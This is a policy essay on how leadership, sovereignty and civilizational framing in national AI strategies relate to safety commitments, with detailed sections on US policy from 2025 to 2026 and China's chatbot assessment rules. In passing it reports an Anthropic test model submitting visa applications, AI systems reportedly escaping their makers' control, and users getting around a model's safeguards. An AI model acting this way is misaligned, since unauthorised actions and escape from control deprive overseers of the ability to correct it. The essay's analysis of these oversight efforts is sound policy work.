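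The codes are also poorly suited to questions about safety. "Become an AI leader" covers both governments that want to lead the world in responsible AI and those that want to beat their rivals, and the human-rights goal is a sub-item of leadership. Three codes mention safety, but they combine it with security, with responsibility and with ethical risk, and the paper doesn't discuss totals for any of them. No code covers sovereignty or civilization. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that later work should add sovereign data and safety frameworks.

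Drafters often combine leadership and responsibility on purpose. In *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) analysed 22 European strategies from 2017 to 2020 and found that they alternate between fear and hope. One of the three researchers sat on committees that were drafting such documents. Belgium's strategy, for example, expresses hope that the technology will leave people more time for family and creativity, then warns that the country may fall behind. Germany wants "AI made in Germany" to become a mark of quality and also insists that machines must serve human needs, so responsibility is part of how it hopes to lead.

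Bucher and colleagues also interviewed three policy advisers, who spoke frankly about the rhetoric. One recalled that a president had imposed it. Another said a strategy aims to create "something like a political mandate for action", which fits the view that these documents help to bring about the future they describe. However, three interviews is a small sample, and the study doesn't examine what anyone did after reading a strategy.

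### Three models that are hard to find in the texts

Commentators often divide AI policy into three models, led by innovation in America, regulation in Europe and the state in China, and place other countries nearer to one or another. If strategies followed this pattern, we might be able to infer something about a country's approach to safety from the model it is nearest to.

Antoine and Chalmers (2026), in *How countries write their AI futures*, compared the latest strategies of 56 countries. They scored each text on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. From these scores they measured whether a text leans towards ethics and regulation or towards growth and innovation, and how much it focuses on practical delivery. They then grouped the countries by their scores on all eight themes and found four clusters.

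| Cluster | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Growth-oriented, with climate and data | United States, United Kingdom, Australia, Denmark, Italy, Sweden, Brazil, Bangladesh |
| Balanced, with ethics and regulation | France, Germany, Canada, South Korea, Saudi Arabia |
| Balanced, with economic and public-sector themes | China, India, Japan, Singapore, Estonia |
| Low emphasis on all eight themes | Finland, United Arab Emirates, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi |

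Few people would describe Japan as following a Chinese model or put Bangladesh in an American camp. European Union members are spread across all four groups.

The split among European strategies is the most useful result for studying safety. Denmark's strategy is closer to the American one than to Germany's, yet Denmark and Germany are both under the EU's AI Act, and the United States has no federal equivalent. Countries with similar strategies can therefore have very different laws. This may be because Danish officials have less need to write about regulation when the EU is already handling it.

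Antoine and Chalmers conclude that the three-model story will mislead people who use it to anticipate regulatory direction. Their evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because they compared strategies with one another and not with the rules that followed. The old idea of a regulating Europe and a reluctant America is still a better guide to duties on frontier developers than the clusters are. Their result is about what governments choose to emphasise, and neither safety nor sovereignty is among the eight themes.

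### Which states write about sovereignty

Temirlan Zhumadilov, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, is measuring how national strategies frame AI. *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence* covers all available strategies from 86 countries between 2017 and 2026, in their various languages. In this study, a frame defines a problem, says what causes it, passes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy. An example would be "We depend on foreign cloud companies, which is dangerous, so we must build our own." A language model extracts the frames, people check its work, and each strategy gets a score for how much emphasis it puts on each frame.

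The results are preliminary and come from a conference abstract. Most strategies combine several frames, and building national capacity gets the most emphasis. Frames about sovereignty and foreign dependence appear mostly in the strategies of lower-income states and middle powers.

That is roughly what one would expect, since a country with its own chips and models has less reason to complain of depending on others. But it makes safety policies harder to compare. Most states that write about sovereignty have no frontier developer to regulate, and many have small regulators with little money. If such a state places few duties on frontier models, the reason might be a lack of money or of developers to bind. Strict duties might show only that the state gives up little by imposing them. Zhumadilov relates the frames to income, region, type of regime and AI capacity, which are the right things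 to account for, but not to safety provisions.

### The words around "safety"

The word "safety" may mean different things to different governments. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to find out what it means in official EU, US and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025 by looking at which terms appear near it. They counted how often two terms appeared together within a 15-word window that moved along each text.

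They used normalised pointwise mutual information so that pairs of words would not score highly just because the words are common. If P(x) and P(y) are the shares of windows that contain each word, and P(x,y) is the share that contains both, the score is log₂[P(x,y) / (P(x)P(y))] divided by −log₂ P(x,y). A score of 0 means that the two words appear together as often as chance would predict, and a score of 1 means that they only occur together.

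| Texts | Uses of "safety" or *anquan* | Closest word, with score | Windows of the closest word shared with "safety" or *anquan* |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 154 | health, 0.517 | 715 of 975 |
| US | 26 | robustness, 0.383 | 14 of 15 |
| China | 196 | stability, 0.242 | 128 of 135 |

Guo and Zhang read this as evidence of three different ideas of what AI is. In their reading, European officials treat AI as a product that needs a certificate, like a medical device. American officials treat it as a system that engineers should make reliable, and Chinese officials treat it as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. The next closest words fit this reading: "security" in the EU texts, "reliability" in the American texts, and "evaluation" in the Chinese texts, where "grading" and "filing" also score fairly high.

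The European finding is solid, if unsurprising, because the AI Act often repeats the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights". The American finding is much weaker. When a 15-word window moves one word at a time, a word that occurs once falls into 15 windows. "Robustness" and "reliability" each fill exactly 15 windows in the American texts, so each probably occurs once. The claim that the US government sees safety as an engineering property may therefore depend on one or two sentences. "Harm" shares ten times as many windows with "safety" as "robustness" does, but it scores only 0.18 because it also occurs often elsewhere.

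The scores don't allow a simple ranking of the three governments either. "Stability" has the lowest score in the table, even though 95 per cent of its windows also contain *anquan*. The score is low because *anquan* is so common in the Chinese texts that finding it in a window is unsurprising.

*Anquan* is the bigger problem because it means both safety and security. The rest of the phrase usually shows which is meant, as in *shipin anquan* (food safety), *guojia anquan* (national security) and *shuju anquan* (data security). Guo and Zhang treat the use of one word for technical safety and national security as a sign of how the Chinese state thinks. They may be partly right, but the language would use the same word for both whatever the state thought. The comparison is also uneven because the EU texts use "security" 93 times and the American ones 25 times. China's 196 uses of *anquan* should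 therefore be compared with the combined totals for "safety" and "security", which are 247 for the EU and 51 for the US. A better test would sort the Chinese uses by meaning before counting them.

The American documents studied include Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The American results therefore partly describe a policy that no longer exists.

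Guo and Zhang argue that cooperation on AI safety fails because governments are not regulating the same thing, and that technical adjustments can't fix this. Their own counts are a reason for some caution, since the EU texts use "systemic risk" 132 times and "general-purpose AI" 216 times, and neither term belongs to ordinary product certification. Governments can also agree on a particular test, such as whether a model helps people make a pathogen, without agreeing on what AI is. A weaker form of the argument is still important, which is that two states that both promise "AI safety" may have promised different things.

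### Why the studies are hard to compare

Faveri and Bhasin left out 11 strategies that were not in English, so their sample may underrepresent civilizational language. A ministry that publishes in English is often writing for investors and other governments, and may keep its talk of civilization for readers at home. Zhumadilov's multilingual collection is less prone to this problem.

Recording only whether a document mentions a subject also hides how much attention it gives that subject. The Obama White House's 2016 report on AI and the economy mentions China three times. The full 2021 report of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up, mentions it 205 times. The later report is far longer, but it still mentions China about six times as often per word. A code for "mentions China" would give both documents a 1. Counting mentions can also mislead, because China's national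 AI plans from those years barely refer to America, although Beijing openly wanted to lead the world in AI.

Measures of emphasis show more variation. *Strategically Constructed Narratives on Artificial Intelligence* identified six common narratives in the AI policies of 33 countries and found that their weight varied between countries and over time. But a text can emphasize a subject without approving of it. The American text that Antoine and Chalmers used, the 2025 AI Action Plan, is in a cluster named partly for climate, although the plan treats climate policy as an obstacle to building power plants.

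Researchers also have to decide which document represents a country. Antoine and Chalmers acknowledge that the legislative recommendations the US government issued in March 2026 would put the country elsewhere on their map. Documents from different branches of one government can also differ. President Trump's 2019 executive order on AI had more rhetorical flourishes, and less about ethics, than two congressional documents from the same presidency. *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2023) rated strategies as high, medium or low on six attributes, such as data management, and grouped them by those ratings. It was published before the 2025 Action Plan, so any difference between its clusters and those of 2026 could come from newer documents as well as a different choice of themes.

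Of the 74 strategies that Faveri and Bhasin coded, 51 date from 2022 or earlier, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. The lack of discussion of frontier models in these older strategies is therefore not evidence that governments were indifferent to them. Updated strategies count as separate documents, so a government that frequently revises its strategy has more influence on the totals.

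Machine coding makes larger samples possible, but it can overstate what a text covers. MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which uses a language model to classify about 1,000 mostly American documents, found that the model tends to classify a text as covering a subject when the text merely contains governance language. This error is especially serious in a study of safety, because a government whose officials write fluently about safety would score highly even if it had no regulator. Human checks help if the checkers look for a duty, budget or office and don't just confirm that the subject came up.

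### How one could test framing against safety

None of these studies examines whether states that use more leadership, sovereignty or civilizational framing have weaker safety provisions, and no other published study appears to.

Several studies come close to asking how sovereignty and civilizational language relates to safety commitments. *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence* (Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster, 2022) compared 22 countries and the EU on the role the state gives itself and on its approach to responsible AI, and found considerable variation. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) examined whether the objectives of 15 to 20 strategies match the policy instruments meant to achieve them. Both papers cover only what governments plan.

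Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, compared 117 policy and regulatory documents with the positions that countries actually hold in a 14-layer supply chain. They found that policies tend to name familiar end products, such as large language models, and to omit the materials, packaging and networking hardware that make them usable. In some countries, what the government holds and what its policy names are "two different lists". Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for safety, between what governments have promised and the laws, staff and completed tests they have in place.

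A proper test would measure framing and safety commitments separately. One team would read the strategies in their original languages and score how much they emphasize each kind of framing, distinguishing a wish for dominance from ordinary ambition, and appeals to a particular civilization from appeals to human civilization as a whole. A second team, without seeing those scores, would record safety commitments from statutes, budgets and enforcement, keeping safety, security and content control as separate categories.

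Researchers would then follow each state over time. In its simplest form, they would estimate:

change in commitments = a + b × earlier change in framing + c × change in the domestic AI industry

Here *a* is the trend that all states share, and *c* is the effect of having more companies to protect. The coefficient of interest, *b*, has a separate value for each kind of framing. A negative *b* for leadership framing would support the race argument, while a positive *b* for sovereignty framing would support the idea that states that control their systems inspect them more. If *b* were near zero, the framing would probably have little bearing on policy, at least for the average state.

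The average state is not the one that matters most. EU members share one AI Act, so on the strongest duties they count as one case, not 27. Most of the remaining countries have no frontier developer, so *b* would mainly describe countries with little at stake. The main exceptions are the United States and China, and because statistical methods can do little with two countries, someone has to examine their records decision by decision.

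## What happened to US safety policy once AI dominance became the aim?

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. That order had required developers of models above a certain size to report their training methods and safety test results to the government. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and did not replace the reporting requirement with another safety duty.

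The new order told officials to review Biden's measures regulating advanced models and to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of the new policy. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the order slightly more broadly, as telling officials to terminate all of those measures.

The timing only weakly suggests that the race with China led to the repeal of Biden's AI order, because a new president introduced both the dominance language and the repeal in the same week. The Republican Party had already promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform, in a passage that said the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" but didn't mention China. Domestic disagreement over regulation and speech would probably have been enough to end the order without any race.

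Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, saying that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The administration's conduct matched his speech. It left its own AI Safety Institute out of the summit, and the institute narrowly escaped large cuts by DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting office, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

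### Safety work inside a plan to win the race

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 states the goal of leadership more plainly than any other American strategy. The White House wrote that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and called the plan a "roadmap to win the race".

The same document contains a fair amount of safety work. It concedes that the inner workings of frontier models "are poorly understood", which makes the models hard to trust in defence and other areas where lives are at stake. It proposes a research programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (explaining why a model produced a given output), control (keeping a system within the limits its operators set) and robustness against attack. It also calls for the government to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical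 weapons. Laboratories that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and the government would enforce this rule.

The AI Action Plan gives federal agencies a list of tasks, none of which binds AI companies, so it can be judged by whether the agencies did them. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked the plan's 103 recommendations against public evidence up to August 27, 2026. It counted seven as complete, 54 as partly carried out and nine as in progress, and could not verify the other 33.

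Testing has progressed further than the other safety items. The government's testing centre published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It also worked with its British counterpart on a published preliminary assessment of the hacking ability of a third, Kimi K3. The Wilson Center found no public evidence of how agencies use the results.

Biosecurity work has progressed much less. A 2024 screening framework still applies to federally funded research, but it relies on suppliers to attest that they comply. The Wilson Center didn't find the promised enforcement or the promised system for suppliers to warn one another about suspicious customers, though it acknowledges that some of the work may be secret. Its review doesn't cover the research on interpretability and control.

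Slow progress on safety might only reflect slow progress on the whole plan, since its data centres and power lines are also mostly unbuilt. But the lack of a stricter screening rule is harder to excuse, because such a rule is mostly a document, and the Wilson Center observes that agencies did best where they could satisfy a recommendation by issuing one.

### Clearing away state laws

Trump's next large step was against state AI laws. In the purpose clause of Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that leadership in AI would bring "dominance across many domains". He also wrote that the country was in a race with its adversaries and that excessive state regulation was getting in the way. The order set up a process for identifying state AI laws to challenge and tied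 federal grants to the outcome. In January 2026 the Department of Justice formed a task force solely to contest such laws in court.

This order fits the race argument better than anything else in the American record, because the government set out to remove duties on developers and cited foreign rivals as a reason. But a president can't repeal a state law by order, so California's disclosure law, SB 53, stands until a court or Congress overrides it.

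In March 2026 the administration presented Congress with a National Policy Framework. According to the Wilson Center, it asked legislators to protect children, prevent censorship, address the effects of data centres on their neighbours and set a national standard that would override some state laws. States would keep their powers over child protection, zoning, procurement and public services. The items the Wilson Center lists do not include a requirement for frontier developers to test their models. The closest recommendation, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that the government "establish plans to mitigate potential concerns" about national security in consultation with industry. None of these proposals has legal force unless Congress enacts it.

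### The institute that lost "safety" from its name

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, to test new models and write guidance on testing. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) that national security had long been a pretext for censorship and regulation. In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) saw the change as a shift from reducing long-term risk towards speed and competitiveness.

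CAISI's new list of tasks partly supports that. It was to assess the state of international competition, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and help ensure US dominance of international standards. But it was also to make voluntary testing agreements with developers and look for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", examples that don't include loss of control.

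In autumn 2026 CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had begun to call AI "super intelligence" and had told agencies to do the same. At the State Department the instruction covered emails, speeches, websites and official titles (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). The centre's tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Unlike the first renaming, which came with a new mandate, this one seems to have changed only the name.

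CAISI's staffing, funding and independence are a bigger worry than its name. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart has, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has filled in.

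In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics fear the White House could now soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, and both could happen.

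The centre still publishes some work, so the Associated Press slightly overstates the case in reporting that it has stopped publishing its research. NIST's publications page lists an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in mid-August; guidance on handling incidents while training and testing models; and a draft on measuring how much a model helps its users do things they otherwise couldn't, which is open for comment until February 2027. The AP also reports that Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing its research.

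The centre's recent published evaluations are of Chinese systems. It tested a model jointly with Britain before release, but that was when it was still the AI Safety Institute. It may well be testing American models in private, since the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. But outsiders can't see the results, and publicly criticising a Chinese model carries no political risk for an American government.

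### Mythos and the order of June 2026

Tom's Hardware reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found thousands of flaws in the major operating systems and web browsers that the software's makers hadn't known about. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for public release. Within weeks, the White House was considering whether the government should vet new models before their release. Axios called this a sea change for an administration that had spent its first year "systematically dismantling" Biden's safety work.

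Trump opens Executive Order 14409 of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), with themes familiar from 2025. He credits America's lead to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and promises a cybersecurity effort that will enhance "our global AI dominance". He then makes a new point, that advanced AI also creates "national security considerations" that call for coordinated action.

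The provisions differ a good deal in their legal force:

| Provision | Whom it binds |
|---|---|
| Better cyber defence of government systems, partly through binding directives | Federal agencies |
| A clearinghouse where government and industry share and fix software flaws | Agencies must create it; companies may join |
| A classified test of models' hacking ability, with a threshold for "covered frontier models" | Federal agencies |
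| Government access to covered models for up to 30 days before the developer gives them to other trusted partners | Nobody; developers may take part |
| Priority for prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | Prosecutors, under existing law |

One clause states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. An early, unsigned draft would have made the vetting compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the review period was cut from 90 days to 30, a change that Politico called a victory for the AI industry.

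The scheme is voluntary and narrow. Only hacking ability determines whether a model is covered, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that deceived its operators, would not be covered if its hacking ability were mediocre. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety towards AI security. It also notes that the order provided no new money, and that the Treasury, which leads on the clearinghouse, had not specifically asked for any for 2027.

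Early access was not entirely new, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give NIST access to major new models before release. The order moved the centre of the work from NIST to the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence service. It gave CAISI no role by name, though NIST's director is one of the officials to be consulted. The Commerce Department declined to tell Axios' *AI+ Government* why CAISI was not given a named role.

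The administration finished the voluntary framework on August 3, but the official who confirmed its existence to CBS News would not describe its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Some secrecy may be justified, because a published test of hacking ability could help hackers, or help a developer keep a model just below the threshold. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, and that nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, check the assessments. This would allow independent review while keeping the tests secret.

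### Deadlines without penalties

On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution" (*The Guardian*, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague 'Morally Binding' AI Deal*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

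The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, now runs US safety policy. According to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), the task force had its first case before its first official meeting, because an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

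Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force adopted its charter on October 15. It commissioned a report on cyber risks, biological risks and "model control and accountability", and assigned one of its vice chairs to build a system for companies to report breaches and other failures. It did not discuss any new laws or rules.

The companies and the task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines at a meeting on December 3. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as saying that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". By December 31, 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to convene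 an independent board committee to review compliance.

Deadlines are an improvement on a moral obligation, because anyone can see on January 1 whether a company has hired an auditor. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The pledges are also still voluntary, and a company could meet every deadline using an auditor it chose and standards it wrote itself.

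### Amodei, Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed up to self-policing, then argued for much stronger regulation in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a federal law for frontier developers that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

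Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped regulation to benefit itself, often through rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

The suspicion has some basis. Anthropic could easily pay for evaluators and lawyers, and Amodei's safety views tend to coincide with the company's business interests. According to the Wilson Center, Amodei has repeatedly called open models, which anyone can download and run, inherently unsafe. Anthropic doesn't sell open models, and Nvidia and other companies have formed an alliance to defend open models. If a law let the government block risky training, its effect would depend heavily on whether officials considered openness itself a risk.

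Still, the charge of regulatory capture fits parts of the proposal badly. The waiting period would most constrain the company with the strongest model, which is often Anthropic. A start-up that trains nothing near the frontier would have no obligations. Capture is at least as great a danger under the present arrangement, in which companies choose their own auditors and the government keeps its framework secret.

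The best Chinese models are some months behind, so a waiting period of two or three months could use up a good part of the American lead. Amodei's plan makes sense if the wait makes AI significantly safer, or if China can be brought to do something similar. Someone who doubts both would reject the plan even if it came from a person with no financial stake in it.

Congress could settle the matter through legislation, but so far it has only proposals. The Congressional Research Service mentions a bill that would require some models to be evaluated before release, and a discussion draft that covers transparency and security testing for frontier AI.

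### Threats, risks and who gets to decide

The administration increasingly talks about AI as a security problem. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) offers a way to think about the effects of this. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 American "speech acts", meaning documents and statements from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. They tagged passages with thirty codes and distinguished threat language, in which speakers name an adversary and call for urgent, exceptional measures, from risk language, in which speakers describe harm that might happen and call for prevention through fairly ordinary regulation.

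The contrast is clearest between Biden's 2023 order and a report by the National Security Commission on AI. Regulation accounts for 20.3 per cent of the codings in Biden's order and 3.3 per cent in the commission's report, while militarisation accounts for 1.6 and 10.7 per cent. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells rightly say the evidence is inconclusive on whether Democrats talk about risk and Republicans about threats. Most of the threat texts come from Trump's first term, but his 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government is an exception, and a commission on national security would write about enemies under any president.

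The texts the paper studies date from 2019 to 2024, so they can't show what the dominance policy did. But the paper's main explanation, that the kind of institution shapes the language it uses, fits 2026 fairly well. The NSA, the Treasury and the cyber defence agency were assigned to design the June framework, which is about hacking.

They also argue that a national security frame can make other countries safer when the danger is shared, but does harm when the aim is to beat a rival. A government that makes its companies guard their models against Chinese spies also protects those models from criminals. The June order has some of both. Finding and patching software flaws protects nearly everyone who uses the software, but the aim of "global AI dominance" gives other governments a reason to hurry.

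The government can also use security powers against a company's own precautions. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk", which, as Klare explains, essentially barred it from federal contracts. In June, a presidential memorandum set binding safety rules for national security agencies. It banned unlawful surveillance with AI and required the systems they adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It also lets the government drop suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policy. Officials apparently accepted some limits on military AI but would not let a company set them.

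### Civilization stays in another document

In its late 2025 National Security Strategy, the White House uses strong civilizational language of the particular kind. It warns that Europe faces "civilizational erasure" and blames migration, censorship and falling birth rates, among other things. When it discusses AI, it uses leadership framing instead, saying it wants American technology and standards to "drive the world forward".

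Civilizational language doesn't seem to have crossed into AI policy. Neither the June 2026 order nor the tasks of CAISI and CAISSI mention civilization. The nearest equivalent is Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order controls the content of those models, but it draws more on a dispute between American parties than on any idea of Western civilization. It doesn't restrict what companies sell to other customers.

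### Why the safety measures came back

The United States is an unusually good case for separating the effects of language from other causes, because the president, the leading companies and the talk of dominance stayed the same between 2025 and 2026. Federal safety measures returned anyway, and they followed events closely.

| What happened in 2026 | What the government did next | Force |
|---|---|---|
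| Mythos finds thousands of unknown software flaws (April) | June order on hacking tests and early access | Voluntary for companies |
| Anthropic's partners report ways around the model's safeguards | Temporary export control on access by non-Americans (June) | Compulsory |
| Reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control | September accord on controls, audits and boards | Voluntary |
| An Anthropic test model submits visa applications | October warning and plans for incident reporting | No new rule yet |

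The White House's framing of AI as a race for dominance hardly changed. In May, Axios found that it still saw beating China as "an existential priority". In November, when the Associated Press asked about CAISSI, the White House promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI". Officials did add a second danger, powerful models in the wrong hands or out of control, after the models' capabilities had become clear. So capabilities and incidents explain the government's action on safety better than a change in framing does, and fear can evidently still lead a government that talks about dominance to act.

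Other explanations are possible. Public anxiety was growing before the midterm elections, although the same incidents caused much of it. The companies' interests also mattered. People at the leading AI companies told Axios that they were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps", and a draft that began as compulsory ended with a voluntary 30-day period. This is roughly what one would expect if industry determined the form of measures whose timing depended on events.

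It is hard to say how far the dominance framing weakened US safety commitments. Trump's order gives the refusal to regulate as a reason for America's lead and rules out licensing a page later, which suggests a connection. But the Congressional Research Service points out that American policy relied mostly on voluntary agreements under Biden too, so dominance alone doesn't explain the voluntary approach. Two losses since January 2025 are clearer. Reports on training and testing are no longer compulsory, and the broad concern with safety has narrowed to hacking and a few kinds of weapon.

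The export control shows that the government will compel companies when it is alarmed enough, though it did so to keep a model from foreigners, not to make it safer for Americans. The incident reporting system is the next chance to restore a general duty. The task force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027, and it has not yet decided whether reporting will be mandatory or voluntary for companies.

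## How does China combine self-reliance, strict rules and calls for global governance?

China, the rival that American officials cite, has had a written plan to lead the world in AI since July 2017, eight years before the White House published its own plan to win. In the New Generation AI Development Plan, the State Council aimed for China to catch up with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), the industry was worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025. If officials still count the industry the same way, China met that target five years early.

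### One language at home, another abroad

Leadership and regulation were both official aims as early as the 2017 plan. The plan called AI a new focus of international competition and set the goal of a first-mover advantage for China. It also linked AI to "comprehensive national power" and "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", in a passage quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The plan also set a goal for China to have its first AI laws and ethical norms by 2025, along with the ability to assess and control AI security risks.

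Self-reliance grew more prominent as the United States restricted chip sales. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China needed AI hardware and software under its own control. That October, in its recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, the Communist Party called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and basic software. It also wanted China to seize the "commanding heights" in applying AI to industry, and in the same passage asked for better AI laws and ethical rules.

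In documents for foreign readers, such as the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 and the Action Plan of July 2025, Chinese officials write about humanity and leave out national rejuvenation.

China uses the particular form of civilizational framing mostly at home. E-International Relations describes a project to digitise oracle bones, ancient texts and inscriptions as a "Chinese civilization corpus" for AI. The 2017 plan is mainly a programme for research and industry, so the article seems to overstate its aims when it says the plan demands that AI strengthen party control and keep out Western ideology. The ideological demands on AI came later, in the rules for chatbots.

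China's language of self-reliance and its calls for global governance conflict less than they seem to. A country that can't buy the best chips has good reason both to make its own and to argue that no country should withhold technology. Beijing's export controls on rare earths are harder to reconcile with that argument.

### What a chatbot has to pass

China has no comprehensive AI law. The State Council included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan. The strictest duties come from the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and six other agencies brought into force in August 2023. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots, its provider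 must complete a security assessment and register the service.

A technical document of February 2024, which became the basis for a national standard in 2025, tells providers how to do the assessment:

1. The company checks its training data. If more than 5 per cent of the material from a source is illegal or harmful, the company may not use that source.
2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, draws at least 1,000 of them and shows that at least 90 per cent of the answers are acceptable.
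3. It tests refusals in both directions. The model must decline at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to decline, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer.
4. It submits the results to the provincial branch of the CAC, which can test the model itself before the national office decides.

Of the 31 risks in the assessment, eight concern "core socialist values", including subversion, separatism and harm to the country's image. Nine are forms of discrimination, and the rest cover business misconduct, violations of people's rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The 2024 document tells companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological weapons, but none of the 31 risks covers these dangers.

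The pass mark would also be too low for catastrophic risks. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable for rude or politically awkward replies, but a model that gave usable instructions for a pathogen one time in ten would be extremely dangerous.

The CAC had registered 302 services under this system by the end of 2024. China has since added other rules that address different harms.

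| Rule | What it requires | What it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and security assessment (August 2023) | Providers test their data and answers before offering a service to the public | Content, with some protection of privacy and against discrimination |
| Ethics review of research (December 2023) | Committees review sensitive projects; outside experts also review highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health | Research ethics, and loss of control in part |
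| Labelling (September 2025) | Providers add visible labels and hidden metadata to generated material; platforms check for them | Misuse, especially fraud and impersonation, and content |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (January 2026) | The state supports AI research and strengthens its monitoring and assessment of AI risks | Security in general, with no specific new test for developers |

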